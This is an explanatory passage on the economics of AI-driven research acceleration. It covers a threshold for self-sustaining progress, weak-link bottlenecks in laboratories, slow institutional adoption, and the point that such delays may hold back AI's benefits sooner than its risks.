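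Their condition for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or researchers is that three effects multiply to more than 1. The effects are how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve a model, and how much a better model adds to research effort. They put the first at about 1 and the second at 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, would therefore have to make AI research over 15 percent more productive.

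Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and it has been rising. They published it in September 2026, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. That report doesn't show that AI research has passed the threshold, because laboratories are also buying more chips.

Weak links also limit progress within AI laboratories. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of progress that stall until AI can help with the remaining part.

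Slow institutions could also hold back the laboratories indirectly. If hospitals, banks and builders can't use a new model, its developer earns less and has to rely more on investors to pay for chips. Research might therefore advance quickly for a few years and then slow down because the rest of the economy has not adopted new models fast enough.

If research continues, delays elsewhere could make the takeoff more abrupt. Suppose AI could raise output tenfold, but the law prevents it for ten years. If governments then lift the restrictions and firms make the change over five years, output grows by about 58 percent a year. Firms would need to find the investment to grow that fast, and new factories take time to build. But a decade of slow growth under such restrictions would not be good evidence that growth will stay slow.

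Slow institutions may not delay the dangers of AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits but may bring the risks forward, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. A model that is superhuman at software could help a criminal attack the financial system years before regulators let a bank use it to approve mortgages.
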